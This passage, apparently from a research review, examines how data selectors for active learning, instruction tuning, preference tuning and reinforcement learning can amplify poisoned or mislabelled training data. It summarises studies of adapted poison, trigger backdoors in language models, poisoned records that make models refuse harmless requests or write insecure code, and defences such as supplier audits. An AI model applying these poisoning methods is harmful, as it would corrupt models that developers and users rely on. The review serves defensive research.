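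Entropy sampling usually dilutes ordinary backdoors, but on CIFAR-10 it amplified even the unadjusted poison. The attacker had already chosen uncertain images, and the model had not yet learned the trigger when it first scored them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with the trigger that adds barely visible disturbances, entropy sampling picked 2.0% of the unadjusted poison over all ten rounds, while random selection picked 12.8%. After adjustment, entropy sampling picked 62.2%. The adjustment raised *E* from 0.2 to 6.2, turning strong dilution into strong amplification.

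### What limits the attack

The attack depends on access to the model's parameters. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poison using a model with a different architecture or a different random starting point, the poison's survival rate and attack success fell to about the level of random selection, though they don't give detailed figures for this drop. Standard techniques for making attacks work across models did not help. The researchers found that different models were uncertain about different images, even when similarly accurate.

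However, the attacker does not need continuing access. Almost all of the adjusted poison enters in the first round, so access to the starting model may be enough. An attacker would have that access if a developer adapted a publicly released model without first training it privately.

High survival also does little harm if the model does not learn the trigger. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the disturbance trigger had an attack success rate of about 10% under every selector, roughly what a model that ignored the trigger would average over ten target categories. With 1% of the pool poisoned, entropy sampling picked 67% of the adjusted images, but attack success was still 10.1%. Forcing all of the poison into the first round did not help the attack either. The same trigger had some effect on CIFAR-10, where attack success reached 25.0% with 0.5% poison.

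The highest attack success rate in the paper, 94%, came from the wave trigger on SVHN with 1% of the pool poisoned. It is weak evidence of selection's effect, because random selection of the adjusted poison already gave 84%. The selector made a much larger difference on CIFAR-10 with the same trigger and share of poison, where attack success was 19.9% under random selection and 52.2% under least confidence.

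The attack also works less well against some scores it was not designed for. Least confidence behaves much like entropy, so adjusting images for high entropy worked well against both. But an image can have high entropy without an especially small margin. On Fashion-MNIST with the wave trigger and 0.5% poison, margin sampling picked 11.8% of the adjusted images, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection.

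The attack would probably be easier to notice in practice than the experiments suggest. Zhi and colleagues describe the poison as undetectable to human annotators, but they simulated the annotators by looking up the correct labels. Accuracy on clean images did stay about the same, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor.

Despite its risk, entropy sampling did not always improve accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with adjusted poison and the wave trigger, final accuracy on the new images was 55.2% with entropy sampling and 57.8% with random selection. On Fashion-MNIST, entropy sampling was ahead by more than two percentage points.

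### Possible defences

Zhi and colleagues suggest three defences but test none. A developer could train the model to make less overconfident predictions, or look for anomalies among the selected images. The third option is to combine several selection rules, or switch between them at random, so that an attacker cannot prepare for one fixed score.

Earlier work gives some support for mixing selection rules. Miller and colleagues found that a mixed strategy defeated their attack on a support vector machine without significantly slowing learning or reducing accuracy. A later review, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), explains that choosing at random among several criteria at each step makes the learner pick adversarial examples less often. These attacks lower general accuracy, so the results do not establish that mixing would stop a backdoor in a deep network.

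Switching between the entropy and least-confidence rules would offer little protection, because both picked about 90% or more of the adjusted poison on CIFAR-10. Adding margin or random selection should help more, but each image chosen by entropy in the first round would still have a high risk of being poison.

Checking how often each label appears might catch the attack as tested. All of the poison in each run came from one category, and the annotators labeled it correctly, so the poison alone would give about 45 of the first 100 images the same label. A random batch of 100 from ten equally common categories would contain about ten images from each. Uncertain images can also cluster in one category without an attack, so a skewed batch would be a reason to inspect the images rather than proof of poisoning. A smaller amount of poison would be harder to detect this way.

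## Attacks on data selection for instruction tuning

The attack on active learning needed access to the model's parameters, but an attack on instruction tuning may need much less. Many selectors are published, so someone who supplies instruction records can run a copy of the selector on them before submitting them.

### How IFD scores an answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced instruction-following difficulty in *From Quantity to Quality*. Let L(A) be a language model's average loss over the words of an answer *A* when it reads the answer alone, and L(A | Q) the average loss when it reads the instruction *Q* first. Then

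IFD = L(A | Q) / L(A).

Suppose an answer has an average loss of 2.0 on its own. If adding the instruction lowers the loss to 0.8, the IFD is 0.4 and the pair counts as easy. If it lowers the loss only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9 and the pair counts as difficult. If the loss rises to 2.2, the IFD is 1.1. Li, Zhang and colleagues discard pairs that score above 1, because the answer probably does not belong to the instruction, and keep the highest-scoring pairs among the rest.

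Dividing by L(A) is meant to account for answers that are hard to predict whatever the instruction. But a high ratio can still come from either a demanding instruction or an answer that has little to do with its instruction, and the score only separates the two when the mismatch is bad enough to push it above 1.

A model trained on the 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 instruction records with the highest instruction-following difficulty (IFD) did better than one trained on all of them. Three human judges compared the two models on 100 instructions and preferred the 5% model on 49 and the full-data model on 26, with 25 ties. On a second dataset, a model trained on the top 10% was about as good as the full-data model. Training on the records with the lowest IFD gave the worst results of all the methods compared.

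IFD is still in use. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which covers generating code for hardware design, discards every record with a score of 1 or more. Some later papers, including *T-SHIRT* (2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), define IFD as a ratio of perplexities rather than losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this version depends on the difference between the two losses and can rank answers differently. An answer whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 scores 0.90 on the original version and 0.82 on the newer one. An answer whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 scores 0.50 on the original and 0.90 on the newer one. Selection could therefore keep a poisoned record under one version and discard it under the other.

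Influence-based selectors, such as LESS, rank records by how much training on them should help with examples of a target task. Quality-based selectors, such as DEITA and AlpaGasus, rank records by a language model's rating of how good they are.

### A supplier who knows the selector

Ren and colleagues studied a setting in which a developer combines a clean pool with records from outside suppliers, one of them malicious. The malicious supplier controls only its own records, not the selector, the training procedure or the clean pool, and it never learns which records the developer selected. It scores its own records with a copy of the selector and submits harmful ones that should rank highly.

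The researchers tested the three kinds of harmful record described earlier: refusals of harmless requests, false statements of fact, and code with security flaws. They used six selectors: IFD, LESS, DEITA, AlpaGasus, a second influence-based method, and one based on topic variety. In the main experiments, the budget was 15% and poison made up about 9% to 10% of the pool, except in the final version of the code test, where it made up 6%. The table shows the enrichment factor for adapted poison and the model's behaviour after fine-tuning.

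| Harmful records | Selector | *E* | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusals | LESS | 5.18 | Refusals reached 19% |
| Refusals | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Truthfulness score fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Truthfulness score fell by 0.3 points |
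| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | Not trained, because IFD selected no poison |

Most of the effect on IFD came from adapting the records. Without adaptation, refusals had an *E* of only 1.21. DEITA diluted unadapted refusals to an *E* of 0.27, while adapted refusals kept almost their original share.

IFD selected the refusals but none of the insecure code, while DEITA excluded most of the refusals but selected every insecure record. DEITA's *E* of 6.67 for code is the ceiling mentioned earlier, and 42% of the set it selected was poisoned. The difference probably comes from how the scores work. A refusal fits almost any request equally well, so the request does little to help predict it, and its IFD is high. Insecure code still solves the problem in the instruction, so the instruction makes it much easier to predict, and its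 IFD is low. A language model that rates quality would probably give a refusal a low rating but give a good one to working code with a subtle flaw.

No single selector is therefore safe in general. LESS amplified the refusals but diluted false facts to an enrichment factor of 0.09, while IFD amplified false facts by a factor of 3.63. Enrichment only roughly predicts damage. IFD and LESS concentrated the refusals to a similar degree, but the model trained on IFD's selection refused five times as often as the one trained on LESS's.

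Ordinary capability tests would not reveal these attacks. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by about one point at most, and scores on a standard programming test hardly changed.

#### Comparisons with random selection

Two experiments compared the selectors with random choice. In the first, Ren and colleagues kept the pool containing the adapted refusals that LESS had amplified, but replaced LESS's selection with a random one of the same size. The enrichment factor fell from 5.18 to 1.11 and the refusal rate fell from 19% to 1%, so the adapted refusals did little harm unless the selector concentrated them.

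The second experiment, on false facts, tested whether IFD also picks the most harmful records. IFD's picks were no more harmful than the same number of false records drawn at random. One training set held 200 false records that IFD had chosen from a pool of 500, and the other held 200 that the researchers drew at random from the same pool. Both sets also included the same 625 clean records. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 30.7% on a multiple-choice truthfulness test after training on either set, compared with 36.2% after training on clean records. When the model wrote its own answers, 64% were true after training with IFD's picks and 63% with the random ones.

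This second result suggests that the harm came from how many false records the selector let through. It does not show that the selector was harmless, because the researchers fixed the number of false records at 200 in both sets, whereas a random 15% of the whole pool would have contained about 75 of the 500. The comparison also used a single training run per set.

#### Larger scoring models

A more capable scoring model made the problem worse. Ren and colleagues computed IFD for the same pool of false facts with three models and kept the top 5%. The enrichment factor was 2.84 with the 8-billion-parameter model, 5.12 with the 14-billion one and 7.04 with the 32-billion one. A better model probably assigns lower probability to false answers, so more of them score as difficult, just as wrong labels do with a more accurate classifier. All three models came from one family, so the trend may not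 hold for others.

The supplier does not need the developer's exact model either. Poison prepared with the 8-billion-parameter model still reached an *E* of 7.07 when the developer used the 32-billion-parameter one. The supplier also does not need to provide much of the pool, because *E* rises as poison becomes rarer.

### Auditing suppliers and combining selectors

Ren and colleagues propose a two-part defence that requires no examples of the poison. The first part is an audit of suppliers. If a supplier provides 100 of 1,000 records and the selector keeps 150, a random selection of the same size would include about 15 from that supplier. A count of 40 would be far outside the normal range, so the developer should inspect that supplier.

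An honest supplier with unusually good data would also stand out, so being flagged by the audit is a reason to look more closely but does not prove malice. The audit also needs reliable records of where data came from, and an attacker can weaken it by posing as several suppliers. When the attacker spread the poison over six supplier identities, the audit detected the attack 48% of the time for false facts and 34% for code. A stricter statistical correction lowered these rates to 28.5% and 17%.

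The second part combines the developer's existing selector with whichever available selector has the lowest rank correlation with it. The developer assigns each record the worse of its two ranks, then selects the records with the best assigned ranks until the budget is filled. A record in the top 2% under one selector but only the top 80% under the other counts as a top-80% record, so it is unlikely to be selected.

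With DEITA as the existing selector, this rule chose AlpaGasus as the partner for false facts and IFD for code. It cut the enrichment factor from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for code. In three runs, the attacked model wrote insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 tests before the defence and in none after it. The defence also reduced the loss of truthfulness by 75%, though Ren and colleagues measured this in only one run.

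Replacing DEITA with the partner would also have kept out the poison, but it would have discarded more of the clean records that DEITA rated most highly. The combined rule kept 96% of these records in the false-fact pool and 90% in the code pool, while replacing DEITA would have kept 51% and 60%. The extra scoring took about one hour on a single high-end processor for a pool of 5,500 records, which is little compute compared with fine-tuning a large model.

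The researchers also tested a supplier who knows the combined rule and uses it to choose among its prepared records. The rule still selected no insecure code, and the enrichment factor for false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. They did not test the harder case of a supplier who writes new records with both selectors in mind.

The choice of partner has had little testing. In the code experiment, IFD was the only candidate, and it rejected all of the poison by itself. In the false-fact experiment, two of the three candidates diluted the poison, but the third, IFD, amplified it about as much as DEITA did. If the rule paired IFD with DEITA on some pool, the defence might give little protection. Low correlation over the whole pool does not guarantee that two selectors disagree about a particular kind of poison, and Ren and colleagues found that arbitrary pairs are not always safe. They report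 no test of the defence on refusals, the payload that changed the model's behaviour most.

### Harmful data that nobody adapted

Most harmful records in a real pool would not come from a supplier who has studied the selector. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how quality-based selectors handle such data. Stricter selection generally kept fewer of the openly harmful records, in which the answer complies with a dangerous request, because the selectors tended to rate them poorly.

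The share of harmful data can rise even when the number of harmful records falls. On one of two datasets, Superfiltering, which calculates IFD with a small language model, removed a larger fraction of harmless records than of harmful ones, so the harmful share rose. A difficulty score thus amplified harmful data without an attacker's help, which is consistent with the slight amplification of unadapted refusals under IFD.

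Harmless-looking records can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the openly harmful entries from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, then searched the rest for outliers. They scored each example by self-influence, which estimates how much one training step on the example would lower its own loss. This score equals the squared gradient norm, so it ranks examples in the same order as the gradient norm used for difficulty-based selection.

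Over 90% of the top-scoring records had very short answers. Whether a model refuses a harmful request appears to depend heavily on the first few words of its answer, and training on very short answers changes those words. A model trained on such records also gives short answers, which limits the harm it can do, so the researchers adjusted the score to favour longer answers.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training, on 100 records and gave it 330 harmful requests. A second language model rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

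| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random records | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 records with the highest adjusted score | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and a model trained on 100 openly harmful records scored 3.55. Developers do not use the adjusted score, but selecting records by the plain gradient-based score also made the model considerably more harmful than random selection did. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on a small set of high-gradient records could therefore damage its safety training even when a content filter would catch nothing in the pool. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five examples of safe behaviour reduced the damage.

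The effect varies between models. Guan and colleagues report that their records also weakened several other models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. Li, Chen and colleagues repeated the 100-record experiment and found a harmfulness score of 3.46 for Llama 2, but training raised the score only from 1.28 to 1.92 for Llama 3 and from 1.69 to 1.84 for Qwen2.

They also measured how many of these outliers a quality-based selector would keep. They mixed 100 records of one kind with 1,900 ordinary ones and applied DataMan, which uses a language model's quality ratings. The table gives the survival rate at three budgets, with the enrichment factor in brackets. The second row covers harmless-looking records found by an earlier method, which looks for records that affect the model in a similar way to harmful ones.

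| Records | Budget 90% | Budget 50% | Budget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 30% (0.3) | 6% (0.1) | 0% (0) |
| Harmless-looking, similar to harmful ones | 95% (1.1) | 88% (1.8) | 32% (3.2) |
| Outliers found with Guan and colleagues' score | 98% (1.1) | 83% (1.7) | 39% (3.9) |

DataMan removed openly harmful records very effectively but amplified both kinds of harmless-looking records, although neither kind had been adapted to DataMan. The amplification did little damage. At a 10% budget, Llama 2 scored 2.05 with the outliers and 1.65 without them, while the difference for Llama 3 and Qwen2 was at most 0.06.

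Li, Chen and colleagues show that an attacker who accounts for the selector's ratings can get over 90% of harmful records selected under a 10% budget and still substantially weaken the model's safety training.

### Share or number of poisoned examples

The harm from a backdoor seems to depend much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, and a high enrichment factor is worrying only if the harm depends on that share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

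In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked just as well at a share more than 20 times lower.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Under the formula they fitted to the results, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when the dataset grows a hundredfold, though they caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well. In *SilentCall*, a separate study of an agent backdoor, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples decided whether a model learned the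 backdoor, while their share affected whether it stayed hidden without the trigger.

A selector can remove poisoned examples from a pool but cannot add them. Suppose a pool of a million documents contains 500 poisoned ones, and a selector with a budget of 10% keeps 300 of them. The enrichment factor is 6, even though the selected data contains fewer poisoned documents than the pool. If the backdoor needs 250 examples, the model would learn it from either the selected data or the full pool, but not from a random 10%, which would contain only about 50 poisoned documents. When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, selection is no more dangerous than training on everything, but it can remove the protection that a random subset of the same size would give. The survival rate multiplied by the number of poisoned examples in the pool is then a better measure of risk than the enrichment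 factor.

Selection cannot increase the number of distinct poisoned examples, but it can lead to more training on each one that survives, because a developer who selects a small dataset may use the computing time saved to make more passes over it. In an experiment described below, training ten times on 5,000 poisoned examples had roughly the same effect as training once on 50,000 different ones, with the same ratio of clean to poisoned data.

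Concentrating poisoned examples within a batch may slightly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that when poison filled between 10% and 50% of a batch, denser batches required more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, and denser batches provide fewer steps for the same number of poisoned examples.

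#### Harmful behaviour without a trigger

The share seems to matter more when the harmful behaviour has no trigger. Ren and colleagues' experiments with the 32-billion-parameter model allow a rough comparison. Training on 200 false records among 825 (24%) lowered the truthfulness score by 6.2 points on average over three runs. Training on all 500 false records in the pool of 5,500 (9%) lowered it by only 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

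Guan and colleagues' table shows a larger contrast. Training Llama 2 on only the 100 outliers from Alpaca made it very harmful, but training it on the full dataset, which contains the same 100 records, had almost no effect. Neither comparison is perfect, since the larger datasets also involved more training steps, but in both, the effect was weaker with the larger dataset.

The likely reason is that clean data counteracts some kinds of poison but not others. A helpful answer to an ordinary request trains the model against unnecessary refusals, so the selector weakens this effect whenever it discards a clean record. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. Clean records lack the trigger, so adding more of them does little to counteract the backdoor. If so, the main concern for refusals, false facts and weakened safety training would be the poisoned share of the selected data,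 while for backdoors it would be the number of poisoned records that survive selection. These experiments cover pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and poisoned preference pairs may behave differently.

#### Poison that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found backdoors that grow stronger as clean data dilutes the poison. In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on the resulting 5,000 examples, which contained no German words, it never answered in German.

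With 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users added to the training data, the new model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German and none from anybody else. Extra training steps do not explain the change, because a model trained equally long on the poison alone still answered 0% of Michael's questions in German.

In a set of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned, with the model answering 59% of Michael's questions in German. It disappeared when all or none were poisoned. In a repetition with new data, the model answered 37% of the questions in German when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and the effect peaked at 35% poisoned, so the exact share that maximizes it is uncertain.

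Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears together with the number task, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German and mostly attributes it to the task. Clean examples have the task without the name or the German influence, and they shift the association to the name. If there are *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean examples, the fraction of the behaviour that the model shows when it reads the name is

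L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

*q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training pulls towards the original model, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

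The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction records eliminated the German answers. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared at 500 poisoned examples but not at 400, so the number of poisoned examples still mattered. But the formula does not explain every case, since a second model learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

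The effect also appears outside number lists. A small network that classifies handwritten digits trained on 500 digits that had a white patch and the false label "7". It then misread 10% of patched digits other than 7 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits without the patch raised this to 60%. Another test used examples of cheating on tasks, with an instruction to care only about passing as the trigger. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under that instruction from 7% to 16%.

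For this kind of poison, a selector that keeps every poisoned example and discards the easy clean examples of the same kind could weaken the backdoor while raising the enrichment factor. Conversely, the backdoor could grow stronger while the enrichment factor falls if one supplier provides nearly all the examples of some task and a filter removes some of them, or the developer adds clean examples to balance the data. The backdoor's strength depends on the proportion of poisoned examples among similar examples, which can be very different from the proportion in the whole dataset.

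Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and purpose-built poison, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. Their results do show that supplier audits have limits. A developer could fine-tune a test model on a suspicious supplier's records alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing them with other suppliers' records.

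## Difficult examples in preference tuning and reinforcement learning

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a language model further on comparisons between answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check. The worse answer in a comparison can be labeled as the better one, and an answer key can be wrong. Either error can make an easy example look hard. But in reinforcement learning, a wrong key misleads the model only if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key, and the most common filter keeps exactly the wrong keys that meet this condition.

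### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model π on such pairs while comparing it with π_ref, a frozen copy from before this stage. The implicit reward of an answer measures how much more likely the answer has become:

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

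The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The reward gap is Δ = r(y_w) − r(y_l), and the loss on the pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Before training, every pair has a gap Δ of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Suppose the model later reaches a gap of 3 on one pair, which gives a loss of 0.05. If the annotator had reversed the two answers, the same model would have a gap of −3 and a loss of 3.05. The gradient is proportional to σ(−Δ), which is 0.05 for the correct pair and 0.95 for the reversed one, so the reversed pair would change the model about 20 times as much. A pair of almost equally good answers falls in between, with a gap near 0 and σ(−Δ) near 0.5. Ranking by loss therefore puts pairs whose labels contradict the model first and weak pairs after them.

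### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that difficult pairs do harm, in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split each dataset in half three times and trained a model on each half. A pair's difficulty was its average loss under the three models that had not trained on it. For each of the four models in this comparison, the difficulty scores had a correlation above 0.92 with how late in training the model learned to rank the two answers correctly.

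The researchers then trained four other models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two datasets. UltraFeedback contains known labelling errors, while the smaller Argilla dataset is cleaner. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult half as well as the easy half lowered the overall win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. The drop was smaller on Argilla. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard had little effect compared with leaving out the hard ones.

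Larger models could use more of the data. Three Qwen-2.5 models trained on the Argilla pairs performed best on the easiest 64% of pairs at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity and that label errors are not the main problem. Their evidence is that performance still dropped when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs.

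That test can rule out only a very high error rate, because reversing a group's labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 120 of them mislabelled, and all 120 are among the hardest 400. The enrichment factor of the hardest 40% is then 2.5, the highest possible at that budget. Yet reversing all 400 labels corrects 120 pairs and corrupts 280, raising the group's error rate from 30% to 70%. The researchers also ran the test on only one model, Mistral-7B, and on the cleaner dataset, where they had less reason to expect many errors.

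In a second, more convincing test, the researchers reversed only the UltraFeedback pairs that a separate reward model flagged as mislabelled. The win rate rose from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama-3-8B. Training on the easier half instead raised it to 28.9% and 25.3%. If label errors that the reward model can detect were the main cause of this gap, correcting them should have closed much more of it. The correction would miss any errors that the reward model shares with the original labels.

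Label noise, as well as capacity, could help explain why the larger models tolerate hard pairs better. Each model's difficulty ranking came from models of its own size, and a better model should separate wrong labels from correct ones more cleanly. If a 14-billion-parameter model puts most of the wrong labels in its hardest fifth while a 3-billion-parameter one scatters them over its hardest third, the best cutoff will fall later in the ranking for the larger model, even if neither can learn anything from a wrong label.

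Among the paper's examples, two of the three pairs with the highest loss in the Argilla data had wrong labels. In one, the prompt asked only for punctuation, but the preferred answer added a long description of a ferry route. The rejected answer only punctuated the text. Three pairs near the 60th percentile had correct labels but required arithmetic, logical inference or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are consistent with a ranking in which hard, correctly labeled pairs appear at moderately high loss and wrong labels become common only near the top.

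Discarding the hard half of the pairs also reduced Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. When the researchers kept 60% of the pairs, the score was 28.6%. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to answers in the wrong format.

### Selecting the pairs with the smallest gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite policy. They score each pair with a model that has already had preference training, then keep the 10% with the smallest reward gap. They justify this by arguing that the gradient is largest when the gap is near zero, but that holds only if no gap is negative. They acknowledge that a negative gap is a sign of a reversed preference, but their selector ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it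 first selects the pairs whose labels conflict most with the scoring model's rewards.

The results were still good. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO.

| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 16.7% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Skywork | 19.4% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
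| UltraFeedback | 19.5% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| RLHFlow | 19.4% | 18.1% | 17.9% |

A random tenth beat the full dataset on three of the four datasets, so part of the advantage over full training came from using less data. The selected tenth did better than the random tenth, which is the fairer comparison, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. When the researchers trained reward models instead, the selected tenth again beat a random one on all four datasets but beat the full data on only one.

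Both papers used UltraFeedback, so dataset quality cannot explain why one found hard pairs harmful and the other found them useful. The scoring models differed. Gao and colleagues used models trained on other pairs from the same dataset, which learn its annotators' habits, while Qi and colleagues used an outside model with its own preferences. A pair that contradicts the outside model may be a labelling error, or it may contain something that model has not learned. Neither paper counts the wrong labels in its selected set, so the enrichment factor is unknown for both.

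A correctly labeled preference pair can still harm training if its two answers are too similar. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divides UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two answers. Training on the pairs with similar ratings was slower and produced worse alignment than training on those with a clear winner. When two answers are nearly identical, DPO can also lower the probability of both, including the preferred one, an effect called likelihood displacement.

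### Poisoned preference pairs

An attacker can use the same reward gap to decide which labels to reverse. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied a dataset of 42,537 pairs meant to teach harmlessness. Their attacker trains a model on the clean data and finds the pairs with the largest positive gap, the ones that model ranks most confidently. The attacker then reverses the labels on those pairs and adds a trigger to the end of each prompt.

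GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers from a Llama 2 7B model, trained for five passes over poisoned data, on a scale from 1 to 5. When 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) were poisoned, the rating was 3.42 if those pairs were chosen by gap and 2.26 if they were chosen at random. Random poisoning needed about 4% of the dataset, roughly 1,700 pairs, to reach 3.43. When 0.1% of the pairs were poisoned, choosing by gap gave no advantage.

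Reversing a label changes the sign of the gap, so the easiest pairs for a clean model become some of the hardest. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test data selection on their poisoned pairs, but a rule that keeps the smallest signed gaps should select them early. The scoring model would not have learned the trigger, so it would process the prompt as an ordinary one with a few odd words at the end. If all 212 poisoned pairs were in the 10% of data selected, they would make up 5% of the selection, up from 0.5% of the full dataset, an enrichment factor of 10.

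Keeping only the pairs with a low held-out loss, as Gao and colleagues recommend, might remove this poison. But each of their scoring models trains on half of the dataset, which would contain about 106 of the poisoned pairs. If that is enough for a model to learn the trigger, the poisoned pairs in the other half will also have a low loss and pass the filter.

The attacker needs access to a model like the victim's, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of the pairs in their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The attack was far less efficient without a trigger. Poisoning 25% of the dataset, chosen by gap, then did about as much harm as poisoning a random 50%.

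Preference data can be poisoned without reversing labels. In the *PoisonBench* (2024) attacks, the adversary alters pairs so that the preferred answer has some unwanted feature. If that answer is otherwise still the better one, the pair may have an ordinary gap and not stand out by difficulty score. Larger models are not inherently more resistant to backdoors in preference data, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). A large model's ability to use more of the difficult pairs therefore should not reassure a developer who is worried about poison.

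### Wrong reference answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples several answers to each problem, and a program gives 1 to those that match a reference answer and 0 to the rest. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard algorithm, then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

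Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the reference answer is wrong. The model answers eight times, and seven answers are correct while one matches the wrong reference answer. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the incorrect answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. With the right reference answer, the advantages would be the same size with the signs reversed.

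The recorded pass rate is 12.5%, so a problem that the model solves seven times out of eight looks hard. A selector that prefers low pass rates would favour this problem, but one that requires a pass rate of at least 20%, like *QUBRIC*, would drop it. The single rewarded answer also has more influence than any answer in a balanced group. In a group of *G* answers with one success, the successful answer's advantage is √(*G* − 1), or 2.65 for eight answers and 3.87 for sixteen. When half of the answers succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.

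#### Keys that the model can and cannot reach

In image classification, every wrong label raises the loss. In reinforcement learning, a wrong key teaches the model something false only if the model produces that wrong answer, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* They call a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces it, as in the example above, and inactive if the model never does. When the key is inactive, every attempt fails, so the problem wastes computation without teaching anything false.

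Dropping problems with a pass rate of 0 or 1, which many developers do, affects the two kinds differently.

| Wrong reference answer | Recorded pass rate | Effect on training | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the model never gives | 0 | No reward signal | Removed |
| One it sometimes gives | Between 0 and 1 | Rewards the error | Kept |
| One it always gives | 1 | No reward signal | Removed |

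The filter keeps every wrong answer key that would mislead the model and removes the harmless ones. This can happen even when the enrichment factor *E* is below 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, and the model sometimes gives the keyed answer on 30 of them. If 400 of the 900 correctly keyed problems also have mixed results, the filter keeps 430 problems, including all 30 with misleading keys. The share of wrong keys still falls from 10% to 7%, so *E* is 0.7.

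Selecting the harder problems from the remaining set would increase the share with wrong keys. The 30 problems with misleading keys might all have pass rates of 50% or less, because the model usually gives the correct answer, which doesn't match the key. If half of the 400 sound problems also have pass rates that low, a filter for the harder problems keeps 230. The wrong share is then 13%, and *E* is 1.3.

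Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested two algorithms that discard groups whose responses all receive the same reward. With wrong answer keys for half of the mathematics problems, neither did consistently better than ordinary GRPO, and both stayed at least 3 percentage points below ordinary GRPO with clean keys, as expected from the table.

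#### How much damage wrong keys do

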